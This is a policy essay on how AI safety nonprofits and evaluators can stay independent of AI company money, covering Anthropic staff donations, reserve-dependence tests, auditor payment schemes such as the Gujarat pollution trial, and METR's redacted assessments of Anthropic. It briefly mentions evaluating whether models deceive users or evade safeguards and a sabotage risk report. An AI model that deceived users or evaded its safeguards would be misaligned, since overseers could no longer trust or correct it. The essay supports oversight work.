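Much of this money will go to other causes, such as global health, poverty and animal welfare. But if AI safety received 1% of the staff pledges and the match, it would get about $700 million at the November 23 price. That is roughly twice what Coefficient Giving has spent on AI safety research since 2017, according to the best available estimate, which is shaky.

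The Public Benefit Fund is corporate money under any of the four rules, because Anthropic wholly owns it. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions "large donations to traditional nonprofits" as one possible use. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, so groups that lobby may find it harder to get this money than groups that do research.

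Anthropic's donation match is a problem for any group that accepts gifts from staff but not from companies. Anthropic adds three shares for every share that a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for every share that a newer employee pledges. If an employee gives a group $1 million with the full match, the group would have to refuse $3 million of the $4 million total because it came from Anthropic.

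None of these sums is safe to budget for. In its share filing, Anthropic calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*), but many cannot sell or give away most of the rest until spring. In the past, some charities counted on grants from the Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried financed through the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and lost them when FTX collapsed in 2022. Anthropic's staff earned their shares legitimately, so courts are unlikely to claw back what they give, but the shares could lose much of their value before staff donate them.

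### Are staff donors independent of their company?

Anthropic's founders control the company, and their wealth depends on it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the share filing, concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through a special class of share. A group should therefore treat a founder's gift as a gift from the company, much as EDF should have treated the Waltons' money as Walmart's.

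Ordinary employees do not control the company, but many have most of their wealth in its shares and depend on it for their jobs. Anthropic seems to see this as a risk to their judgment. Fortune (2026) reports that it asks job candidates how they would feel if a decision made for safety reasons sent the stock to zero.

Staff donors could also shape the field without making demands. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* suggests that these donors will favor groups whose work makes Anthropic look responsible over groups like PauseAI, which wants to halt AI development. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest revision of Anthropic's safety policy and wrote that employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review the company. The policy requires such reviewers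 to have no financial interest in Anthropic. But a reviewer that owns no shares could still depend on donors whose giving rises and falls with the share price.

Employees, however, do not always share their employer's views. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff made political donations that went against their boss's politics and lined up with Anthropic's. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, and each decides separately where to give. Some may want to fund critics of the industry because they know its risks well.

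Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that many company leaders were warning about AI before they had companies, and that outside experts are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. This is a good answer to the claim that company money created the alarm, but it is less useful for predicting whether employees would fund criticism of their own company.

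The prospect of donations from Anthropic staff who were about to become rich did not stop at least one safety group from criticizing the company. On the day Anthropic priced its shares, the Center for AI Safety signed a statement accusing it of racing to build the technology it warns about (*Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, Center for AI Safety, 2026). In March, Transformer had found that the center had no published policy on donations from AI company employees. A group that already pays salaries with such donations might behave differently.

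The conflict weakens once a donor has left the company and sold the shares. Giving the shares away weakens it less. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Coefficient Giving, invested early in Anthropic. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), they moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit so that they would not profit personally, but the nonprofit will still have more to give if Anthropic does well.

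AI groups currently differ on whose money they accept. METR told Transformer in March that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It now refuses money from all AI company employees. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, does not accept donations from companies that develop the most advanced AI or, for now, personal gifts from their staff. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. FAR AI and MIRI, two AI safety research groups, had no published policy on gifts from employees of such companies.

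An evaluator has good reason to follow METR, because its findings can directly move the share price that such a donor's wealth depends on. An advocacy group can more easily accept modest gifts from ordinary employees if it treats gifts from founders and executives as gifts from the company. Any group that takes staff money should total the gifts linked to each company, because donors who own the same stock are not independent sources of funding.

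### A test of dependence

A group can measure how much it depends on one company by adding the company's own grants to gifts from the company's staff, founders and major shareholders, then dividing the total by the group's yearly spending. In 2011, Walmart itself provided none of EDF's budget, but the combined share was about 15%. A group can also work out how long its reserve would last if all that money stopped.

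Suppose an AI safety group spends $8 million a year and has $1.5 million in reserve. Each year it receives $2 million from an AI company and $3 million from that company's staff. If both sources stop, the reserve covers the $5 million annual shortfall for 3.6 months.

| What stops | Yearly gap | Share of spending | How long the reserve lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's grant | $2 million | 25% | 9 months |
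| All staff gifts | $3 million | 37.5% | 6 months |
| The grant and half the staff gifts | $3.5 million | 43.75% | 5.1 months |
| The grant and all staff gifts | $5 million | 62.5% | 3.6 months |

A group that looked only at the company's grant would think it had nine months to find new money. The worst case may be unlikely, because hundreds of employees would rarely all stop giving at once. But a fall in the share price could reduce the grant and the employees' gifts at the same time. A gift of Anthropic shares worth $3 million when trading opened on November 19 was worth about $2.4 million at the close on November 23.

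If the $3 million included a full three-to-one company match, employees would have given only $750,000 of it and the company $2.25 million. That would raise the company's direct share from 25% to about 53%.

The reserve should also be in cash or in investments that have little to do with AI. A reserve invested in AI stocks, as some of Epoch AI's funds are, would shrink just as donors with AI shares were giving less. If this group's reserve lost 40% of its value, it would last about two months.

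The test measures whether a group could survive losing a funder, not whether the funder has influenced it. The two are connected, because a group that would run out of money in 3.6 months could hardly follow the Sierra Club in refusing another $30 million. This group would need a $5 million reserve to survive a full year without either source. With its current reserve, it would have to limit the combined money from both sources to $1.5 million a year, or just under 19% of its spending. A group far above that level could lower its limit each year and put some of the money it receives now into its reserve.

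## Choosing how the money is paid

The same sum from the same donor can leave a group independent or restrict what it does, depending on who chose the recipient, who set the amount and who can stop the payments. The table compares six common arrangements.

| Structure | Who chooses the recipient | Who sets the amount | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project grant | The funder | The funder, for one project | The funder, at the next payment or renewal |
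| Unrestricted multi-year gift | The funder | The funder, once | Nobody until the term ends, if the promise is binding |
| Endowment | The donor, once | The donor, and then the investment returns | Nobody, though markets can shrink it |
| Pooled fund | The fund's administrator | The administrator, within what donors put in | The administrator, or donors who stop refilling the pool |
| Fee from the company assessed | The company | The company and the evaluator, by negotiation | The company, by hiring someone else |
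| Compulsory levy | A public or independent body | A law or a regulator | Lawmakers |

Three yearly grants of $1 million total the same as a binding three-year gift of $3 million, but they give the donor two chances to leave after reading something it dislikes. A project grant also lets the donor pick the subject, so a group that relies on these grants has to find other money for work its donors don't want.

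An endowment removes the donor's influence almost completely, which is one reason donors rarely offer one. It is also expensive, because a group that spends $4 million a year needs $100 million if the endowment pays out 4% annually. Meta tried something similar for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. It put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to cover six years, and separate trustees must agree before anyone can end a board member's contract. But the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, so the trust works more like a long grant than an endowment.

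For an advocacy group, an unrestricted multi-year gift is usually the best realistic choice. A levy would suit such a group badly, because a public body would have to decide which campaigns deserved the money. Evaluators have more options because someone else can order, price and check their work. Nearly all the evidence on payment structures is about groups like evaluators.

### Certifiers that applicants choose and pay

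Applicants' fees pay for many environmental checks, including fishing certificates, carbon credits and the Science Based Targets initiative's validation of corporate climate targets. The Marine Stewardship Council, which WWF and the food company Unilever founded in 1997, sets a standard for sustainable fishing and licenses a label for seafood that meets it, while outside certifiers inspect the fisheries. Each fishery picks its own certifier and pays it, usually between $15,000 and $120,000, according to *A review of formal objections to Marine Stewardship Council fisheries certifications* (Christian, Ainley and colleagues, 2013). A fishery that passes needs yearly audits and a later reassessment, which bring the certifier more work. *Seafood Stewardship in Crisis* (2010) warned that certifiers who read the criteria leniently might expect more business.

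Conservation groups and others can object to a certificate, and an adjudicator, typically a lawyer, hears the case. Of the 19 objections filed by the end of 2012, only one had stopped a certification. The fisheries that passed despite an objection made up 12% of certified fisheries but 35% of certified seafood by weight.

The rules for objecting partly explain why only one objection in 19 succeeded. An objector had to show a serious procedural error and a score so unreasonable that "no reasonable certification body" could have given it. A certifier could therefore be generous on every close call and still win. A new stock assessment released during the Pacific hake certification indicated a higher risk of overfishing. The certifier did not take it into account, and the adjudicator ruled that the procedures allowed this. Several contributors to the review also worked for Greenpeace, Oceana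 and the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition, which had filed some of the objections.

The Marine Stewardship Council counts differently from its critics. *The MSC objections procedure* reports that groups have objected in 46 completed assessments since 2001, and that four out of five of these objections changed the assessment. Two fisheries failed to get a certificate, and adjudicators dismissed just over 10% of objections after a hearing without any changes. These figures are compatible with the critics' because objections often add a condition or correct a score but very rarely stop a certificate.

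Defenders of the system add that companies everywhere pay their own auditors, which is true but does not show that the practice works. They also say, as HuffPost's *Protecting B.C. Salmon Stocks* puts it, that the council receives no money directly from the fishery or the certifier. But businesses pay the council to use its logo, and the fee rises with the volume of seafood. These fees grew from 7% of the council's budget in 2006 to 49%, or $10.2 million, in 2011. The council therefore gains when more seafood is certified, even though no fishery pays it for a certificate.

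In February 2025 the Marine Stewardship Council began a pilot in which Assurance Services International, the body that oversees the certifiers, investigates most objections. In *Changes to the MSC Objections Process*, the council promises decisions in two to three months instead of up to nine, at lower cost. When Assurance Services International reviewed 50 past objections, it agreed with the adjudicators more than 95% of the time, which is reassuring only if the adjudicators were right. The pilot changes who hears objections, but fisheries still choose their certifiers.

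The record of carbon offsets is worse. A company buys offsets to pay for emission cuts elsewhere, and the developer of each project hires an auditor to confirm that the cuts are real. Cynthia Giles, a former US Environmental Protection Agency official, and the law professor Cary Coglianese examined 95 projects that earlier research had found to significantly overstate their benefits. All were registered with Verra, which runs the largest registry in the voluntary market. Of the Verra-approved auditors still active in December 2024, 64% had approved at least one of these projects, according to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025).

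This suggests that the problem extends beyond a few bad firms. The 64% figure is not an error rate, because it would include a large firm that had approved hundreds of sound projects and one bad one. Giles told Mongabay that auditors may unconsciously read the evidence in their clients' favor (*Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds*, 2025). *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (Giles and Coglianese, 2025) concludes that more auditing will not rescue the market.

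Lenient standards, poor data and ordinary mistakes could explain some of these failures. Finding out how much the payment arrangement matters would require changing it for some auditors and not for others.

### The Gujarat trial

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, did this with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollution in the air and wastewater, and report to the regulator.

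The system already had safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. Judging by the prices, many auditors seem to have cheated anyway. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

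The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
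- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the trial, the colleges repeated readings at a sample of those plants too, so the researchers could compare the auditors' readings with the colleges'.

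| Result | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors put just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit on a repeat check | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | About 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot in boiler smoke. The repeat checks found that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants, but assigned auditors still reported a suspicious number of readings just below the limit.

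Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The share of readings these firms reported as compliant was 18 percentage points lower when someone else had assigned and paid them, so better firms joining the new system can't explain the result. Comparing these firms' readings with the repeat checks gives a less certain estimate, because that sample is much smaller.

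About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the drop was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Limiting the influence of a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group reduces the drop to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

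The way the regulator enforced the limit explains this pattern. It seldom imposed its toughest penalties on plants slightly over the limit, but in over 70% of cases where readings were more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power. Honest reports gave the worst polluters a reason to clean up because the regulator was ready to act on them. An honest report on an AI model may change much less if no regulator, customer or insurer would act on it.

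### What the trial can and cannot support

The researchers tested the four parts as one package, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. There is some evidence that the bonus for accuracy had an effect, because reported pollution at assigned plants jumped just when the bonus began. That comparison was not randomized, so another change at the same time could have caused the jump.

Duflo and colleagues expect that the parts depend on each other. If a plant can still choose its auditor, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some repeat checks. If nobody repeats the readings, an assigned auditor can take the fee and skip the work, or accept a bribe. Copying only one part, such as the central pool, therefore can't be expected to cut false reports by 80%.

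The trial also left open how to raise the money. The researchers raised funds for the pool themselves, so they did not have to make reluctant companies pay. They estimated the total cost at around $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but described both figures as tentative. Two years was too short to show whether the colleges doing the repeat checks would eventually collude with the auditors.

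The trial is good evidence that payment can corrupt an auditor's findings, but it provides almost no evidence about how payment affects an advocacy group's agenda. An auditor takes measurements that someone else can repeat the next week, whereas an advocacy group decides which problems to raise. A repeat check would not have caught Save the Children's withdrawal from the soda tax campaigns, because there was no measurement to repeat.

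AI evaluators fall between the two. A second team can repeat a test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks, if it has the same model version and access. But whether a company's safety plan is adequate is a matter of judgment, and honest evaluators could disagree. The Gujarat trial also had 42 audit firms in its first year, and they could do much the same work. AI has far fewer evaluators, and they specialize, so purely random assignment could send a biology team to test a model's hacking skills.

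### What a harsh report costs an evaluator

Suppose an evaluator expects another $2 million of work from an AI company. It would have a 10% chance of losing the client after a mild report and a 50% chance after a harsh one. Writing the harsh report instead of the mild one therefore costs the evaluator an expected $800,000, which is 40% of $2 million.

| Arrangement | Work that depends on the company | Added chance of losing it | Expected cost of a harsh report |
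|---|---|---|---|
| The company chooses the evaluator | $2 million | 40 points | $800,000 |
| The company has paid $1.5 million in advance and cannot get it back | $0.5 million | 40 points | $200,000 |
| An outside body assigns clients at a fixed fee | None | None | $0 |

The true loss may be smaller, because an evaluator that loses a client can sell some of the time it frees up to others. A reputation for honesty may also attract clients who want a report that outsiders will believe. But an evaluator would need many such clients to make up for $800,000.

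With the same figures, repeat checks alone are a weak protection. If a second team repeats one test in five and always notices leniency, the penalty for a lenient report would have to reach $4 million, twice the value of the remaining work, before the expected penalty (20% of $4 million) matched the $800,000 gain from leniency. A much smaller penalty is enough once an outside body assigns the clients.

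Even an evaluator that charges a company nothing for an evaluation can lose income over a bad result if it sells the company something else. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) describes firms that sell training data to AI companies and also rank those companies' models. One is Scale AI, whose customers included OpenAI and Cohere. Such a firm could lose data sales if it ranked a customer's model poorly.

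An evaluator that sells training data can also bias its rankings unintentionally. Bansal and Maini used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to stand in for the experts at two rival data firms. They trained one copy of a third model on each expert model's answers, then had GPT-4o and Claude judge the two copies on 805 questions. Claude preferred the copy trained on its own answers 61% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred the Claude-trained copy only 49% of the time. This shows how a firm's experts could favor a customer whose model was trained on their answers, but the judges were AI models, not people, and the researchers saw no such effect in Scale AI's rankings. An evaluator that wants the full benefit of assigned clients should refuse other work from the companies it tests.

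### The AI Safety Fund

AI companies already pay into at least one pooled fund. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million. The four companies, three foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn contributed, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The fund pays for research, including work on how to test models, but not for audits of particular companies.

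The Meridian Institute, an outside organization, ran the AI Safety Fund until it announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over. The next round of grants gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a "rigorous review process" but does not name the reviewers. The recipients included Apollo Research, FAR.AI and SecureBio, which all test AI models.

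A pool protects a recipient from any one donor. If OpenAI disliked a grantee's work, it could not cancel the grant by itself. But a pool gives much less protection against an interest that all the corporate donors share, such as avoiding a costly rule, especially when their own association runs the pool. The change of administrator may not have altered any grants, but it removed the main barrier between the companies and the choice of recipients. It happened because an outside organization closed, not because anyone decided the barrier was unnecessary. A pooled fund's founding documents should therefore name a backup independent administrator, or at least specify who will choose one.

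A pool can also make it unclear how a group's own funding rules apply. Apollo Research refuses grants from organizations it evaluates, but it accepted one from a fund that several AI companies had paid into. This may be consistent with its rule, since no single company made the grant. A group with such a rule should still say whether it covers pooled money.

The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, has a stronger design. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor vehicle industry fund it jointly. One committee oversees the research and another reviews the results, and both work independently of the funders and of each other. An AI fund could copy this without a new law if a government or a large foundation were willing to pay a share.

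### Making companies pay without letting them choose

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper on how outsiders should check AI companies, starts with the rule that an auditor's pay must not depend on the result. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard for evaluations contains the same rule. The rule is easy to adopt and prevents the crudest form of influence, but it would not change the $800,000 in the example, which comes from future work, not the current fee.

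Other professions also limit how much an auditor may earn from one client, usually to 10% or 15% of its yearly fees. With a 10% limit, an auditor needs at least ten clients, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that the limit for AI might need to be higher. An auditor could also take on other kinds of clients, though this would take staff away from the work that matters most.

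The paper lists several other possible payers, including insurers, pools run by regulators, businesses that use AI in risky settings, and an industry-wide levy. It finds insurers and regulators the most promising, insurers because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer pays only up to the limit of its policy, so it has little financial reason to investigate a disaster far larger than that. The paper recommends no particular model and calls for more research, with progress by the end of 2026. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators, who know the problem well and whose own funding would depend on whatever replaced the current system.

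The November 2026 paper by Kalkar and colleagues is much more specific. It proposes a law requiring AI companies to pay into a common fund before any evaluation takes place. Fees would depend on the amount of work, on a sliding scale with smaller companies paying less. A fund administrator would then choose and pay the evaluators, and neither companies nor evaluators would have any role in the administrator's governance.

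Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a plan. A committee would first reject bids that were technically weak or insecure and only then compare prices. If several evaluators qualified, they could take turns. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not pick a replacement. The evaluator would receive its fee in stages as it completed the work, regardless of its findings. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests and incident investigations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto them.

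This proposal shares the Gujarat system's two most important features: an outsider chooses the evaluator, and the money comes from a common pool. Its checking is looser, because an oversight body would review a selection of evaluations, some chosen at random, with no set rate comparable to Gujarat's 20%. The proposal also rules out paying evaluators more for finding more failures. Gujarat's bonus would comply with that rule because it rewarded readings that matched the repeat check, not high readings. An AI version of the bonus would work only for tests with a measurable result.

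Existing institutions support parts of the plan. American public companies must pay fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors, and drug companies pay fees that fund the government's review of their products. These examples show that a compulsory fee is workable, but they are not precedents for assigning private auditors, because public companies still hire their own and government staff review the drugs. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is a closer precedent, since it can appoint an expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited company hired its auditor directly.

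| Arrangement for AI | Status in December 2026 | Who picks the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Fee from the company assessed | In use | The company |
| AI Safety Fund | In use since 2023, for research | The Frontier Model Forum |
| Pay that does not depend on the result | A standard from the AI Evaluator Forum | The company |
| Payment by insurers or from a regulator's pool | An idea that needs research | The insurer or regulator |
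| Compulsory fund with assigned evaluators | A proposal that needs a new law | An independent administrator |

Several of the bodies the compulsory fund would need, including the administrator, do not exist yet or have no authority over AI. Meanwhile, the leading AI companies and the Trump administration have backed a voluntary accord that would let companies keep choosing their evaluators.

A compulsory fund could also make evaluators dependent on its administrator. If one administrator assigned most of the work, evaluators would worry about displeasing it, and companies would have a strong reason to lobby the people who appoint it. Published rules and fixed terms for committee members, both part of the proposal, would help. Depending on the administrator would still probably be safer than depending on the companies, since the administrator would not lose sales over a harsh report.

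A law that set up a fund would also have to require companies to give evaluators access to their models. Otherwise, companies could still withhold access, which is their most effective form of pressure. Assignments should probably last longer than a single test, because evaluators need time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest periods of more than a year in fields where getting to know a client is costly.

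Until a law exists, evaluators can adopt parts of the design themselves. An evaluator could ask a foundation to commission and pay for the test, with the company supplying only access. If the company has to pay, the evaluator could publish a standard price and collect the whole fee before testing starts. Several evaluators could also let a neutral third party assign each job, and set aside money to repeat one test in five. Nobody has tested these measures separately, and a company could still refuse to take part. But a company that rejected a neutral assignment and insisted on choosing its own evaluator would have to explain why.

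## Writing the partnership or evaluation agreement

Even a group that takes no money from a company must agree with it on what the group may examine and publish, and on how the company may use the group's name. Pollution Probe left most of this out of its deal with Loblaws. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) was more careful in 1990, when it agreed to help McDonald's reduce waste.

### EDF's terms with McDonald's

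EDF and McDonald's formed a joint task force on August 1, 1990. Three months later, the Los Angeles Times' *McDonald's to Do Away With Foam Packages* reported the main terms. McDonald's would not pay EDF and could not use EDF's name for promotion. The company did not promise to follow EDF's advice, and neither side committed to a joint report. A witness for McDonald's confirmed in court in 1994 that each side also paid its own expenses, according to a transcript on McSpotlight, a website critical of the company.

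Some of the terms that look like concessions by EDF also protected it. McDonald's was free to reject the advice, so EDF did not share responsibility for everything the company decided. McDonald's also could not hold EDF to a text EDF disliked, because EDF had not promised to sign a joint report. The two sides eventually wrote a plan together, but only after they had found enough to agree on.

EDF also got good access. Members of its team each worked in a restaurant for a day, and the witness said McDonald's had given them "a complete open book". Persuading the company's suppliers to cooperate took much more effort. An AI evaluator could have the same trouble with an AI company's contractors and cloud providers, so the agreement should list which of them will take part.

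### What the partnership changed

In early November 1990, McDonald's announced that it would replace its foam "clamshell" boxes with paper packaging. The first products to change accounted for 75% of its foam containers. The task force then produced a two-year plan of 42 initiatives, pilot projects and tests, according to CBSM's *McDonald's Waste Reduction Task Force*, a case study on a site about changing public behavior. The plan included reusable shipping containers and pump dispensers to replace condiment packets. A senior manager regularly reported to the McDonald's board on progress, so the plan did not depend on EDF staying involved.

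Over the next decade, McDonald's eliminated more than 300 million pounds of packaging and cut restaurant waste by 30%, according to EDF's *McDonald's saves billions cutting waste*. The page estimates savings of $6 million a year, not the billions in its title. CBSM gives the same figures for packaging and waste but says McDonald's recycled 2 million tons of cardboard, twice as much as EDF reports. Neither source explains how the 30% was measured, and it could refer to waste per restaurant or per customer.

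It is also unclear how much of this EDF caused, since McDonald's would probably have changed its packaging in some way without EDF. Environmental groups had criticized the company for years, and the clamshell had become a symbol of a throwaway society. McDonald's had already switched to recycled napkins and pledged to buy $100 million of recycled materials a year for its new restaurants. When it dropped foam, the president of its American operations said some studies supported the material but "our customers just don't feel good about it".

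Without EDF's advice, McDonald's might not have given up foam. Just over a week before announcing that it would do so, McDonald's told EDF that it planned to expand foam recycling to all its restaurants. EDF argued against this in phone calls and meetings, pointing out that the company could not recycle the 60% of packages that customers took out of the restaurants, and that paper would reduce the bulk of the packaging by 90%. EDF also told McDonald's how environmentalists were likely to react. So public pressure probably explains why McDonald's wanted a change, and EDF's advice helps explain why it chose paper. The advice was also consistent with EDF's long-standing preference for paper and cardboard, which predated the deal.

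EDF's influence on the later waste reductions is harder to judge. The changes saved $6 million a year, so McDonald's had a reason to make them without EDF, and neither source compares McDonald's with a similar chain that had no environmental partner.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's 2026 work at Anthropic is the best recent example of an AI evaluation whose terms are partly public. From August 12 to October 29, METR studied whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI helping with research. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens that METR used mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

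METR held about 15 interviews and saw data that AI companies normally keep secret. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of this data, which includes training metrics, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests but gave METR more access than it expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

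Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is a combined score from many benchmarks, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

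Readers with only the benchmark scores therefore cannot rule out a very small speed-up. METR had more evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The agreement allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. It allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration, which was one of the most important parts for judging what happens next.

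Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

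Anthropic's reason is plausible, because evidence of what speeds up AI research could help a competitor speed up its own. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell how many of the redactions were necessary for safety.

On the same day, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR found that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

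The public version of the August report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

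METR could make this criticism because it had seen the private version and had sole control of its conclusions. Anthropic could presumably have redacted that version's wording, since it was not public, but it did not. This is some evidence that Anthropic was not using redactions simply to avoid embarrassment.

### Scope and access

If the agreement doesn't set a clear scope, a company can steer the evaluator toward easy questions, as companies steered CENGO toward easy targets in Pakistan. For example, an AI company could offer plenty of data on a model's cyber skills and very little on whether the model deceives its users. The agreement should state the question the evaluator will answer as well as the materials it will receive.

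The agreement should also say whether the evaluator can run its own tests or only read the company's results. Reading internal records was a sensible way to study the pace of research, but it would be a poor way to find out whether a model can evade its safeguards. If the company may decline requests, the evaluator needs the right to publish what it asked for and did not get, because readers may otherwise assume that it saw everything.

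The length of access also matters. METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work, which was enough for one question. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the assessment window for four companies was one month. An evaluator with so little time should state in its report which questions it did not get to.

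### Payment and in-kind support

EDF's rule that each side pays its own expenses is harder to follow in AI because testing can require a lot of computing. If the company provides computing credits, the agreement should state their value and require the company to deliver them before the work begins, so that it cannot cut them off midway.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. With the same announcement, Anthropic began the employee-like access it had promised in September. Six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This is a form of operational dependence, though it may be unavoidable, since a company has good reason to keep its most sensitive data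 on its own machines. METR can reduce the dependence by writing and holding internal discussions elsewhere.

### Company review before publication

A company that shares secrets needs to read the report before publication, but its check for secrets can turn into a negotiation over the findings, or it may never finish reading. METR kept the check separate from the findings in its study of four AI companies, which could block the disclosure of non-public evidence but had no editorial control, according to Backlist. METR could also tell readers that, apart from the redactions it had noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR would have had to list a great deal of missing evidence before it could say the same about its November assessment.

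An evaluator that reviews a company's own report needs to see the text before and after the company's cuts. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both versions, so METR could check whether the public one was misleading. The terms of a later review were weaker in this respect. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 report relied heavily on non-public evidence, and that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

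Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that if evaluators publish only a verdict, without the evidence behind it, nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. AI companies also learn about each other's safety methods mostly from what they publish, so redactions can slow the spread of good practice. Cotra accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

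If a company has to redact the main evidence, a second evaluator could read it under the same confidentiality rules and say whether it supports the first evaluator's conclusions. This would be similar to the repeat checks in Gujarat. Nobody seems to have tried it in AI, and the company would have to trust another group with its secrets.

### The right to report insufficient evidence

An evaluator that can only pass or fail a model has no good option when the company's evidence is weak. If it has found no danger, it may feel it has to pass the model, and the company can then present a lack of evidence as proof of safety.

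METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report avoided this. The company had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR considered too small and too loosely worded to show much. Anthropic's summary of the survey also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests.

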